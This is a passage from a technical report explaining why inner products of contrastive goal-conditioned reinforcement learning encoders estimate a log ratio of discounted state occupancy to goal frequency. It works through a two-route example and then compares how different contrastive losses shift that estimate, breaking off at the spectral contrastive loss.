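# What inner products of contrastive goal-conditioned representations estimate

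## Background: learning to reach goals from unlabelled trajectories

Contrastive reinforcement learning trains an agent, usually a real or simulated robot, to reach whatever goal a user names. The agent learns from recordings of past behaviour that have no rewards or labels. Each recording, called a trajectory, contains the states the agent passed through and the actions it took, in order. Training fits two neural networks, called encoders. One turns a state and an action into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns a goal into a vector. Training raises the inner product of the two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries) when the goal came later than the state in the same trajectory. The trained agent favours actions whose vectors have a high inner product with the goal's vector.

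It is a little surprising that this works, since the training data doesn't label which actions are good. It works because the inner product estimates the logarithm of a ratio of two visit frequencies. Stating this precisely requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning.

### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning describes the world as a set of states. For a robot arm, a state might be the joint angles plus the positions of the objects on the table. In each state the agent chooses an action, such as a motor command, and the world moves to a new state, usually with some randomness. The new state depends on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s.

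In the standard setup, the agent also receives a numerical reward at each step and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) reviews this framework at length. The central object is the Q-function, Q(s, a), the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on.

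Given the Q-function of a decent policy, an agent can improve on that policy without planning by taking the action with the highest Q-value. Only the ranking of actions matters, so adding the same amount to every action's value in a state, or multiplying all the values by the same positive number, changes no decision. Contrastive methods rely heavily on this.

There are two broad ways to estimate a Q-function. Monte Carlo methods average the outcomes that followed an action in the recordings. Temporal-difference (TD) learning fits the value at one step to the reward plus the discounted predicted value at the next step, so it can learn from single transitions without needing the rest of the trajectory. Contrastive reinforcement learning in its simplest form is a Monte Carlo method.

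### Giving the policy a goal

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains one policy that takes a goal as input and acts to reach it. The policy is written π(a | s, g), where the goal g is usually another state, such as particular positions of a robot arm and a block.

The obvious reward is 1 when the state equals the goal and 0 otherwise. It spares the designer a lot of tuning. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) mentions an earlier project that needed a cost function with five carefully weighted terms to get a robot to stack one brick on another. But an agent very rarely receives the reward of 1. In the paper's toy example, the state is a string of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the goal is a random target string. The reward there is −1 at every step short of the target, which is equivalent. With more than 40 bits there are over a trillion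 strings, so a standard algorithm will never receive a reward other than −1 and has nothing to learn from.

Hindsight Experience Replay introduced hindsight relabelling, which treats a state the agent reached as if it had been the goal. The paper gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The shot failed, but it shows how to score on a net placed further to the right. In the same way, every trajectory demonstrates how to reach the states it visited. Relabelling is valid because the goal affects what the agent does but not how the environment responds. On a task of flipping bits to match a target string, a deep Q-network, a standard TD method, solved strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it.

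### Why an exact match pays nothing

Bit strings can match a goal exactly, but positions in a room almost never do. Suppose a cart on a track is aiming for the 2-metre mark, and motor noise scatters its stopping point around its target with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. However well it aims, its chance of stopping at exactly 2 metres is zero, so the expected reward is zero at every future step, for every action and every policy. *C-Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2020) notes that, in general, the Q-function for a reward of 1 when the state equals the goal is always zero in a stochastic, continuous environment, so it can't rank actions. The exceptions are contrived, such as a goal that coincides with a buffer the cart runs into.

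Relabelling hides this problem. Relabelled data contain exact matches by construction, so a network trained on them will output nonzero values, but it is unclear what those values mean. They can't be the expected reward, which is zero. *C-Learning* also rules out the probability density of future states. If episodes end at the goal, relabelled Q-learning gives values between 0 and 1, whereas a density can exceed 1. For example, a density spread over an interval of length one half has an average of 2 there, so it must exceed 1 somewhere. This is a problem more for the theory than for practice, since relabelling plainly helps.

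One fix is to count the goal as reached within some tolerance, as Andrychowicz and colleagues did in their robot experiments. The Q-function then has a clear meaning as a scaled probability of landing inside the tolerance. But a person has to pick the tolerance and, more problematically, the measure of distance, which is easy to choose for object positions but not obvious for camera images.

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the choice by defining the reward as a density:

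r_g(s, a) = (1 − γ) · p(next state = g | s, a)

In a world with finitely many states, p is a probability, and this reward has the same expected value as giving a reward of 1 − γ each time the agent lands on the goal. In a continuous world, p is a probability density, which can be positive even where the probability of an exact hit is zero. For the cart, aiming at the mark gives a density of about 4.0 per metre there, and aiming 20 centimetres short gives about 0.54. The reward is therefore more than seven times larger for the first aim, even though both have zero probability of an exact hit. Measuring in centimetres would divide both densities by 100 without changing their ranking.

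A learning agent cannot compute this reward because it does not know the dynamics of the world. But Eysenbach and colleagues use the reward only to analyse their method and never compute it during training.

### Discounted state occupancy

Adding up this reward over time gives a Q-function with a simple reading. The reward t steps from now has weight γ^t, and its expected value is 1 − γ times the probability of being at the goal one step after that. Writing k = t + 1 for the number of steps until the agent is there:

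Q_g(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^(k−1) · p(state k steps later = g | s, a), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

The right-hand side is the discounted state occupancy of g. This occupancy is the distribution of the state reached after a geometrically distributed number of future steps, given a starting state, an action and a policy. With γ = 0.9, the weights on successive steps are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. They add up to 1, so the occupancy is a probability distribution over states, and the value of an action for a goal is that distribution evaluated at the goal. In *The successor representation, gamma-models, and infinite-horizon prediction*, Janner (2021) imagines that the episode ends with probability 1 − γ after every step. The occupancy is then the distribution of the agent's final state.

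Occupancy depends on how long the agent stays at the goal as well as when it arrives. Papers often describe it as the probability of reaching the goal, which can mislead; *PRTS* (2026) and *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (2026) are recent examples. Suppose γ = 0.9 and two agents are both certain to reach the goal. The first passes through it at step 3 and never returns, so its occupancy there is 0.081. The second arrives at step 5 and stays for good, so its occupancy is 0.9^4, or about 0.66, roughly eight times as much.

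Sampling from the occupancy takes no mathematics at all:

1. Pick a state s and the action a that followed it, anywhere in a recorded trajectory.
2. Draw a number of steps k, with probability (1 − γ)γ^(k−1) for each k.
3. Look k steps ahead in the same trajectory and take the state recorded there.

If the recording is long enough, that state is an exact sample from the occupancy of the behaviour that produced the trajectory. Sampling it requires no world model or labels.

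Papers differ on whether future states are counted from the present step or the next one. The formula above starts from the next step and gives step k the weight (1 − γ)γ^(k−1), as do all later formulas here. *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* (Zheng, Salakhutdinov and Eysenbach, 2023) and *ViSA* (2026) use the same convention. Eysenbach and colleagues' 2022 definition starts from step 0, so the present state counts as one of its own futures. *C-Learning* is inconsistent. Its formal definition starts at step 1 but gives step k the weight (1 − γ)γ^k, so the weights sum to γ instead of 1, while its sampling formula starts at step 0. These differences matter when comparing raw numbers between papers, but they don't affect the choice of action. Starting from step 0 multiplies every action's occupancy by γ and, if the agent is already at the goal, adds the same 1 − γ to each.

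### Contrastive training

Sampling from the occupancy is easy, but to choose actions, an agent needs to know how high the occupancy is at a given goal and which action would raise it. A full probability model of future states would provide this, and such models work well for low-dimensional goals. Eysenbach and colleagues tested one on a robot pushing task, and it performed worse than contrastive training once the goal had four or more dimensions.

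Contrastive learning replaces the modelling problem with a comparison. The network sees pairs that belong together and pairs that don't, and learns to score the former higher. Here a positive example is a future state drawn by the three steps above, paired with the state and action it followed. A negative example is a state drawn independently of that state and action. The score, or critic, is the inner product of the two encoders' outputs:

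f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a) · ψ(g)

In the 2022 experiments by Eysenbach and colleagues, a typical training step draws 256 state-action pairs from stored experience, each with one future state. The encoders turn these into 256 state-action vectors and 256 future-state vectors, each containing 64 numbers. The inner products between the two sets form a 256-by-256 table. The diagonal entries are the positives, which match each pair with its own future state, and the other 65,280 entries serve as negatives. The loss treats every entry as a yes/no classification of whether the state came from that pair's future. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the diagonal entries and lower the rest. Reusing the batch this way takes little compute because each future state passes through its encoder only once.

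A state counts as a positive because the agent reached it, regardless of which goal, if any, the agent was commanded to reach during the recording. This is hindsight relabelling again, but here it provides the whole training signal. Eysenbach and colleagues make the same point, suggesting that their paper roughly shows that relabelling is a reinforcement learning algorithm in its own right.

A second network, the policy, takes the current state and a goal and learns to output actions that the critic scores highly for that goal. Training cycles through fitting the critic, updating the policy and collecting new trajectories. More recent work has kept the core of this approach. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026), for instance, describes the standard method as an inner product of two encoders, with positives taken a geometrically distributed number of steps ahead and negatives drawn uniformly from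 the dataset.

### Where the method came from

The earliest precursor is the successor representation, from Dayan's *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (1993), which argued that a representation should treat two states as similar when similar states follow them. In its basic form, it is a table of expected discounted visits from every state to every other. The table can be learned by TD methods, and multiplying it by a list of rewards gives the states' values. It needs a row and a column for each state, which rules out images. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) addressed a different problem, learning useful features of speech, pictures and text. Its networks learn to pick the true future out of random alternatives, with a separate score for each fixed number of steps ahead. The scores take no action as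 a separate input, so they do not directly compare what different actions would lead to. *C-Learning* added the action as an input and drew the number of steps from a geometric distribution. It trains a classifier to tell future states from random ones, and a TD version of the training rule lets it evaluate policies other than the one that collected the data. Eysenbach and colleagues then showed in 2022 that C-learning is one member of a family of contrastive methods. The simplest member drops the TD step and performs about as well. They also proved that its critic, the inner product of the two encoders' outputs, encodes a Q-function for the density reward.

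## Why the trained inner product is a log ratio of visit frequencies

Eysenbach and colleagues' 2022 proof combines two facts. First, under the density reward, the value of an action for a goal equals the discounted occupancy of that goal. Second, the optimal score for a network trained to distinguish an action's real futures from random states is the logarithm of the ratio of that occupancy to the goal's frequency among the random states. Both proofs are short, but a small decision problem with numbers comes first to make them easier to follow.

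### The two-route example

An agent stands at a start and wants to be at position G. It has two actions:

- FAST puts the agent on G after one step, but still moving. It overshoots to another position, X, and stays there for good.
- SLOW takes the agent to a waypoint, W. From there, the data-collecting policy goes to G and stays there with probability q. Otherwise it goes to X for good.

Goals in this example are positions, while a state also includes the agent's speed, so sliding across G counts as being at G. Many benchmark tasks work this way. In one 111-dimensional maze task used by Eysenbach and colleagues, the goal is only a pair of coordinates. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) shows a simulated robot that reaches its goal at high speed, overshoots it and runs into a wall.

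With γ = 0.9 and q = 1, the first step has weight 0.1 and all later steps together have weight 0.9. After FAST, the agent is at G on the first step only, so the occupancy of G is 0.1. After SLOW, it is at G on every step except the first, so the occupancy is 0.9. SLOW therefore has nine times the occupancy of FAST, even though FAST reaches G sooner.

### Value equals occupancy

Write d(g | s, a) for the discounted occupancy of goal g after action a in state s. Proposition 1 of the 2022 paper is the identity

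Q_g(s, a) = d(g | s, a)

where Q_g is the value under the density reward, r_g(s, a) = (1 − γ) · p(next state = g | s, a). The sum of rewards in the background section already has this form, but one step in it still needs a proof. The reward t steps from now depends on the state and action at that time, s_t and a_t, and the agent could be in many different states by then. Averaging over them gives

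E[ p(s_{t+1} = g | s_t, a_t) ] = p(s_{t+1} = g | s, a)

The left side is the chance of landing on g next, averaged over everywhere the agent might be after t steps. The right side is the chance of being at g after t + 1 steps. The two are equal by the law of total probability, as long as the next state depends only on the current state and action. Multiplying both sides by (1 − γ)γ^t and summing over t turns the left side into the value and the right side into the occupancy.

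This matches the example. FAST receives a reward of 0.1 immediately, because it is certain to land on G, and nothing afterwards. SLOW receives nothing on the way to W and then 0.1 at every later step, for a discounted total of 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.9.

There is a second route to the same identity. In *C-Learning*, Eysenbach and colleagues wrote the occupancy as a recursion:

d(g | s, a) = (1 − γ) · p(next state = g | s, a) + γ · E[ d(g | next state, next action) ]

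This is the Bellman equation, the consistency condition that every Q-function satisfies, with the density reward as its reward. For γ below 1 it has only one bounded solution, so the occupancy and the value are the same function. For SLOW, the first term is zero and the occupancy of G from W is 1, which again gives 0.9.

The identity is exact when the count of future states starts from the next step, as it does here. The 2022 paper starts the count from the present step, so the two sides differ by a harmless factor of γ for all later steps.

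Proposition 1 involves no learning. It means that any method for estimating how often an agent visits a state, such as contrastive training, can also be used to estimate a Q-function.

### The best possible classifier

Eysenbach and colleagues analyse the binary noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) loss. *Noise-contrastive estimation* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2010) introduced the idea of fitting a statistical model by training a logistic regression to tell real data from artificial noise. Gutmann and Hyvärinen showed that this works even for models whose density does not integrate to 1. This is useful here because an inner product of two vectors need not behave like a normalised probability.

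The critic's score f(s, a, g) can be any real number. The logistic function σ(f) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)) turns it into a probability, the critic's estimate that g is a positive example. Training maximises

E[ log σ(f(s, a, g⁺)) + log(1 − σ(f(s, a, g⁻))) ]

where g⁺ is a positive example, which follows the occupancy d(g | s, a), and g⁻ is a negative example, which follows the goal marginal p(g).

To find the best score, collect every term that involves one particular combination of s, a and g. The combination turns up as a positive with frequency p(s, a) · d(g | s, a) and as a negative with frequency p(s, a) · p(g). Writing y for σ(f(s, a, g)), its total contribution is

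p(s, a) · [ d(g | s, a) · log y + p(g) · log(1 − y) ]

If the critic can choose each score independently of the others, it can maximise each of these brackets separately. The derivative of the bracket with respect to y is d/y − p/(1 − y), abbreviating the two frequencies to d and p. Setting it to zero gives

y = d / (d + p)

When d and p are both positive, the second derivative is negative everywhere, so this is the only maximum. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) uses the same calculation to find the ideal discriminator, the network that tells real images from generated ones.

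Since y = σ(f), the score is the log-odds, f = log(y / (1 − y)). Substituting the best y gives

f*(s, a, g) = log [ d(g | s, a) / p(g) ]

The asterisk marks the ideal critic. The factor p(s, a) cancels, so the frequency of an action in the data affects its ideal score only through p(g). The units also cancel, because switching from metres to centimetres would divide both d and p by 100 and leave the ratio unchanged.

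Now suppose that the training pairs in the two-route example come only from the start, half with each action. The goal marginal of G is the average of 0.1 and 0.9, so p(G) = 0.5. Out of 100 positives for SLOW, 90 are G. Out of 100 negatives, 50 are G. So when the critic sees SLOW paired with G, the pair is a positive 90 times in 140, and the best estimate is 0.64. The odds are 90 to 50, or 1.8, and the score is log 1.8 = 0.59. For FAST there are 10 positives to 50 negatives, so the odds are 0.2 and the score is log 0.2 = −1.61. The other positions work the same way:

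| Action | Position | Occupancy d | Goal marginal p | Ratio d/p | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAST | G | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| FAST | W | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | −∞ |
| FAST | X | 0.9 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.69 |
| SLOW | G | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.59 |
| SLOW | W | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.69 |
| SLOW | X | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | −∞ |

A score of zero means that the position is exactly as common after this action as among the negatives. A positive score means it is more common, and a negative score means it is less common. Statisticians call this log ratio the pointwise mutual information between the state-action pair and the goal. *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) explains that the inner products of word vectors in word2vec, a language-processing system, estimate the same quantity for a word and its neighbours, up to a constant, if the negatives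 follow the words' ordinary frequencies.

The calculation assumes one negative for each positive. Other proportions, and other losses, add an offset to the score, which the next section covers.

### From the score back to the value

Lemma 4.1 of the 2022 paper puts the two results together. Exponentiating the ideal score gives d(g | s, a) / p(g), and by Proposition 1 the numerator is a value:

exp f*(s, a, g) = Q_g(s, a) / p(g)

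In the example, multiplying exp f* by p(G) gives the occupancies, 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for FAST and 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 for SLOW. The lemma uses the value of the data-collecting policy, averaged over the goals it was pursuing, which can differ from the value of a policy trying to reach g.

Eysenbach and colleagues describe 1/p(g) as a multiplicative constant. For a given goal, it takes the same value whatever the agent does, so it doesn't affect the choice of action, but it varies between goals. After SLOW, position W scores 0.69 and G scores 0.59, yet the agent's occupancy of G is nine times its occupancy of W. W scores higher because it is rare among the negatives. Comparing scores between goals therefore requires much more care than comparing them between actions.

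An agent that only has to choose actions doesn't need to know p(g), so it avoids the hard problem of estimating the density of camera images. *C-Learning* (Eysenbach et al.) points out a further benefit for agents that collect data as they learn. New data keep changing p(g), and therefore the classifier's target, but the best action for a given occupancy doesn't depend on p(g).

The critic estimates the logarithm of a value, but several papers blur the distinction between the two. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024) describes the critic as proportional to the Q-function. That can't be right for the ideal binary NCE critic, because the scores of −1.61 and 0.59 have opposite signs, while the values of 0.1 and 0.9 are both positive. The method summary in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2025) sets the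 log ratio equal to Q_g / p(g), which is impossible because no real number equals its own logarithm. *Three Steps at a Time* puts the exponential in the right place. Its Q-function is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ) because its reward is 1 at the goal, but this is another factor that all actions share.

These slips are harmless when the scores are used only to rank actions, because the logarithm preserves order, but they matter when someone does arithmetic with the scores. The difference between two actions' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their values. Here it is 0.59 − (−1.61) = 2.20, or log 9, while the difference in value is 0.8. Averaging scores also causes errors. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to choose between FAST and SLOW. Its occupancy of G is 0.5, the ratio to p(G) is 1, and the correct score is log 1 = 0. Averaging the two scores gives −0.51, which corresponds to an occupancy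 of 0.3. Exponentiating the scores before averaging them gives the correct ratio of 1. For the same reason, using raw scores in place of values in the Bellman equation would give the wrong answer.

### The actor step

Once the critic is trained, choosing an action is simple. For the current state and the commanded goal, the agent takes the action with the highest score:

best action = argmax over a of f(s, a, g) = argmax over a of [ log Q_g(s, a) − log p(g) ]

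The second term is the same for every action, so the action with the highest score also has the highest value. The agent picks SLOW for goal G, because 0.59 is greater than −1.61, and FAST for goal X.

Comparing scores one by one works for two actions but not for a robot arm, whose motor commands vary continuously. This is why the method needs its separate policy network, also called the actor. Because the score is a differentiable function of the action, training can compute which small change to the action would raise the score, and adjust the actor's weights accordingly. The quantity it maximises is the average score over many states and goals:

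E over s and g of [ E over a from π(a | s, g) of f(s, a, g) ]

The logarithm helps here because one policy network has to serve all goals and may have to trade off performance on some against performance on others. Since p(g) enters the score as a separate term, −log p(g), it adds a constant to the average score over goals, regardless of the policy. With exponentiated scores, p(g) would divide the value, and goals that are rare in the data would count for more.

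Papers differ in which goals they use to train the policy. Eysenbach and colleagues pair each state with a random goal from the stored data, while *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* uses goals that came after the state in that data. In theory, the choice doesn't change the best policy if every goal has some chance of being paired with every state, because the best action for one goal doesn't depend on the other goals. In practice, the choice can matter because networks have limited capacity and training time.

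On image tasks, Eysenbach and colleagues also add the policy's entropy to the actor's objective, which rewards the actor for keeping its actions somewhat random. The best policy then depends on whether the critic outputs a value or its logarithm. If the entropy term has a weight of 1, the best policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp f. For goal G, it picks SLOW 90% of the time and FAST 10%, in proportion to their occupancies. If the critic output the value itself, the same objective would give 69% and 31%.

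### What the proof assumes

The derivation assumes exact training averages, which would take unlimited data, and a critic whose scores can all be set independently. In a continuous world, a finite dataset almost never contains the same state twice, so each state-action pair has a single recorded future. Trained on such a dataset, this critic would give a score of minus infinity to every recorded state outside that future, including many that the action could easily have led to. A network can give useful scores to new combinations because it treats similar inputs similarly, but this also means its scores can't all be set independently. The ideal critic is therefore best understood as a limit that a good network approaches with more data and capacity.

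The inner product also restricts the critic. The ideal scores form a table with a row for each state-action pair and a column for each goal. Vectors with D entries can reproduce this table exactly only if its rank is at most D, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of the same D rows. The two-route example shows the error that results when the vectors have too few entries. If each vector has a single entry, then ψ(G) = 1, φ(start, FAST) = −1.61 and φ(start, SLOW) = 0.59 give the correct scores for G. The score of 0.69 for FAST and X then requires ψ(X) = −0.43. But this makes the score for SLOW and X equal to −0.25, which implies an occupancy of 0.35 for a position that SLOW never leads to. *Approximation in Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) analyses the general case, in which the encoders capture the D strongest patterns in the table of log ratios and the error depends on how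 quickly the remaining patterns weaken. Whether the 64 entries used in the 2022 experiments are enough depends on the task.

Occupancies over all goals add up to 1, so for each state-action pair the average of exp f* over the negatives must also be 1. For SLOW, this average is 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.45 × 0 = 1. Ma and Collins prove that binary NCE recovers the true probabilities if the family of possible scores can meet this condition for every input at once. If it can't, the method may fail even when the family could get the relative scores of all outcomes right. This would be serious for control because the error could shift all of one action's scores up or down relative to another's, and the actor compares scores between actions. An inner product can meet the condition if one entry of ψ(g) is the same for every goal. The matching entry of φ(s, a) then raises or lowers all of that pair's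 scores together, and a flexible encoder can set it to the right level.

The data must also cover the cases being scored, an assumption called full support. Goals are rarely a problem when negatives are the positives of other pairs, since any state that appears as a positive for one pair also serves as a negative for others. Missing actions are a bigger problem. If the recordings contained only SLOW, no training term would involve FAST, and its score would be arbitrary. The actor searches for the highest score, so it tends to choose actions whose arbitrary scores happen to be high. When the agent can't collect new data to correct these scores, Eysenbach and colleagues add a term to the actor's objective that rewards it for imitating the recorded actions.

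The table's score for FAST and W is minus infinity, whereas a real network can only output a large negative number. SLOW still scores higher for W, so the choice of action does not change.

Trajectories also have to continue indefinitely, or at least long enough that the discarded weight is negligible. Li and colleagues show that when a fall or a crash ends the episode, the contrastive score describes which states the surviving part of the future contains but omits how much of the future survives. Suppose two actions both put a robot on its goal at the next step. After one, it stays there for good, and after the other, it falls one step later. With γ = 0.9, the occupancies of the goal are 1 and 0.1. But positives can come only from states before the fall, so for both actions every positive is the goal, and both get the same ideal score. Li and colleagues train an additional network to estimate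 the surviving share of the future and add the logarithm of that estimate to the score. They also give short trajectories less weight in the critic's loss. In twelve simulated tasks where failure ends the episode, their robots spent at least about as long at the goal as robots trained the standard way, and much longer in nine of the tasks.

Finally, the recorded states must include everything that influenced both the choice of action and its outcome. Huang, Bo and Zhang (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a short corridor beside a pool of lava, where a bad gust of wind pushes anyone moving forward into the lava. The demonstrator can feel the wind and moves forward only when it is safe. The learner's data don't include the wind, and forward moves in them almost always lead to the goal, so the critic gives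 those moves a high score. If the wind is favourable half the time, a learner that copies the forward move without feeling the wind will end up in the lava on half its attempts. The critic has correctly estimated the log ratio for the recorded behaviour, but the demonstrator moved forward only in safe wind, while the learner does so whatever the wind. More data from the same demonstrator would not reveal how often the learner will fail.

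## How the loss function changes the estimate

The ideal score log(d/p) is specific to binary NCE with one negative per positive. Most working systems use a slightly different loss, some with hundreds of negatives per positive and many with a softmax in place of the yes/no classification. These changes add an offset to the log ratio, and if the offset varies with the action, the agent can pick the wrong action. With another family of losses, the score estimates d/p itself instead of its logarithm.

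### Binary NCE over a whole batch

Eysenbach and colleagues prove their result for one negative per positive, but their code labels every off-diagonal entry of the batch table a negative. In a batch of size B, each state-action pair then has one positive and B − 1 negatives. The effect on the ideal score takes a short derivation, which repeats the earlier one with more negatives. The contribution of one combination of s, a and g becomes

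p(s, a) · [ d(g | s, a) · log y + (B − 1) · p(g) · log(1 − y) ]

This is largest at y = d / (d + (B − 1)p), and taking the log-odds gives

f*(s, a, g) = log [ d(g | s, a) / p(g) ] − log(B − 1)

For B = 256 the shift is −5.54. In the two-route example, the scores for G fall from −1.61 to −7.15 for FAST and from 0.59 to −4.95 for SLOW. The gap is still 2.20, so the agent still picks SLOW. But a position that is as common after the action as among the negatives now has an ideal score of −5.54 instead of zero. An algorithm that uses exp f directly as a ratio would therefore get a value 255 times too small. The shift also affects comparisons between critics trained with different batch sizes, because going from 256 to 1,024 lowers every ideal score by another 1.39.

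The constant in word2vec's inner products has the same origin. Word2vec's training contrasts each observed pair of neighbouring words with k random pairings, and *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) showed that this shifts the pointwise mutual information by −log k. The B − 1 negatives in the batch correspond to the k random pairings.

Levy and Goldberg's analysis also covers vectors too short to fit the whole table. Minimizing the loss then gives a weighted fit, in which errors on frequent pairs count more than errors on rare ones. This suggests that a contrastive critic's scores will be least accurate for rarely taken actions. On English Wikipedia with k = 1, their trained vectors missed the best possible value of the objective by 31% with 100 entries each, and by 7% with 1,000.

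### A softmax over goals

InfoNCE replaces the separate yes/no classifications with a multiple-choice question. In its usual form, the critic has to pick out a state-action pair's own future state from all the future states in the batch. The loss for pair i is

−log [ exp f(s_i, a_i, g_i) / Σ_j exp f(s_i, a_i, g_j) ]

The fraction is a softmax, which turns a row of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. One candidate in the row comes from the occupancy d and the others come from the goal marginal p. By Bayes' rule, the probability that candidate g_j came from d is proportional to d(g_j | s_i, a_i) / p(g_j). The loss is therefore lowest when exp f is proportional to this ratio within each row.

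It only has to be proportional, though. Adding a number c to every score in a row multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by e^c, which leaves the loss unchanged. So the ideal critic is

f*(s, a, g) = log [ d(g | s, a) / p(g) ] + c(s, a)

where c can be any function of the state and action. Suppose training happens to end with an offset of 3 for FAST and 0 for SLOW. The score of FAST for G rises from −1.61 to 1.39, which beats SLOW's 0.59, and the agent overshoots the goal. Any offset in favour of FAST larger than 2.20 does this. The training loss gives no warning. If the candidates after FAST are X and G, the softmax gives X a probability of 91% with or without the offset.

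In a trained network, c depends on the initial weights and on how the network generalises, so it need not be large. However, the actor will tend to choose actions with high offsets.

The offset leaves relative values intact when comparing goals for one state-action pair (apart from the effect of p(g)), but not when comparing actions, as an actor does. *PRTS*, which trains a robot model with language instructions as goals, treats the offset as harmless on the grounds that relative values are preserved. It also trains with a softmax in the other direction, which removes most of the problem.

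### Removing the offset

Li and colleagues give an exact correction. Without an offset, exp f* averages 1 over the negatives, so with an offset of c it averages e^c. Subtracting the logarithm of that average from each score removes c. For FAST, whose offset is 3, the average is 0.5 × 4.02 + 0.45 × 40.2, or about 20.1. Its logarithm is 3, and subtracting 3 restores the score of −1.61. In practice, the correction requires enough negatives to include some of the states the action leads to.

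The InfoNCE version of the method that Eysenbach and colleagues tested in 2022 uses a penalty instead. They add this term to the loss for each row:

0.01 × [ log Σ_j exp f(s_i, a_i, g_j) ]²

For an ideal critic, the quantity in brackets, called a log-sum-exp, is c plus the logarithm of the sum of the row's ratios. The ratios average about 1, so their sum is about B and the log-sum-exp is about c + log B. The penalty therefore pulls every offset towards −log B, or −5.55 for a batch of 256. In the original derivation, the offsets go to zero because it replaces the sum with an average, but this difference doesn't affect the choice of action. A coefficient as small as 0.01 can work because the softmax loss doesn't change with c and so doesn't oppose the penalty.

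The penalty is approximate because the derivation ignores the positive in each row and treats the logarithm of a random sum as the logarithm of the expected sum. Both shortcuts matter most for actions with very predictable outcomes. Suppose one action leaves the future as spread out as the negatives, so that every ratio is 1. With 256 candidates, its log-sum-exp is 5.55. Another action confines the future to a region that holds 1 in 500 of the negatives, so the ratio is 500 inside the region and 0 outside. The positive alone contributes 500 to the sum, and the log-sum-exp averages about 6.5. The penalty therefore pushes the second action's offset about 1 lower than the first's, a small bias against predictable actions. An error of this size can reverse the choice only between actions whose occupancies of the goal are within a factor of about 2.7.

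### A softmax over state-action pairs

The other way to avoid the problem is to turn the multiple-choice question around. In backward InfoNCE, the critic sees one future state and has to pick out the state-action pair it followed:

−log [ exp f(s_i, a_i, g_i) / Σ_j exp f(s_j, a_j, g_i) ]

The softmax now runs down a column of the batch table instead of along a row. Every score in a column involves the same goal, so only an offset that depends on the goal alone can cancel. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* gives the resulting ideal critic, which is log(d/p) + c(g) in this report's notation. The offset c(g) is the same for every action, so it doesn't change how the actions are ranked.

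Because c(g) is arbitrary under this loss, scores for different goals cannot be compared. Knowing p(g) does not help, although it is enough to correct the scores from binary NCE.

*Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses the backward loss. It keeps the log-sum-exp penalty from the code it builds on, although an ideal backward critic would rank actions correctly without the penalty.

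*PRTS* shows another advantage of a softmax over state-action pairs. Every step of a demonstration shares one instruction, such as "stack the blocks". In a softmax over goals, the correct goal is therefore the same at the first step and the last, and the critic learns little about progress. *PRTS* gives each state-action pair a target weight that shrinks by a factor of γ for each step remaining. With γ = 0.9, a pair at the end of a demonstration gets 2.9 times the weight of a pair ten steps earlier, so the critic has to score the later pair higher to match the targets.

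Many systems add the two losses together. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use this symmetric loss in *Learning Temporal Distances* and state that its ideal critic for large batches has a single free constant. This is because the row loss allows offsets that depend only on the state and action, and the column loss allows offsets that depend only on the goal, so an offset allowed by both must be constant.

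A constant offset is useful for planning as well as for choosing actions. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* plans a route by adding up scores along a chain of waypoints, where each waypoint is the goal of the step before it. An offset that depended on the goal would bias the plan toward some waypoints. The method uses the symmetric loss for these scores, and its constant offset adds the same total to every chain of a given length.

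The table shows the ideal scores for G under each loss. Any offset that a loss leaves free is set to 3, except the offset for SLOW under the softmax over goals, which is set to 0.

| Loss | Ideal critic | FAST | SLOW | Agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary NCE, 1 negative | log(d/p) | −1.61 | 0.59 | SLOW |
| Binary NCE, 255 negatives | log(d/p) − 5.54 | −7.15 | −4.95 | SLOW |
| Softmax over goals | log(d/p) + c(s, a) | 1.39 | 0.59 | FAST |
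| Softmax over state-action pairs | log(d/p) + c(g) | 1.39 | 3.59 | SLOW |
| Symmetric | log(d/p) + c | 1.39 | 3.59 | SLOW |

### Losses that fit the ratio itself

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, proposed a loss for images that contains no logarithms or exponentials. Their positives are two altered copies of the same picture. With a state-action pair and a future state in their place, and h for the inner product φ(s, a) · ψ(g), the loss is

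−2 · E[ h(s, a, g⁺) ] + E[ h(s, a, g⁻)² ]

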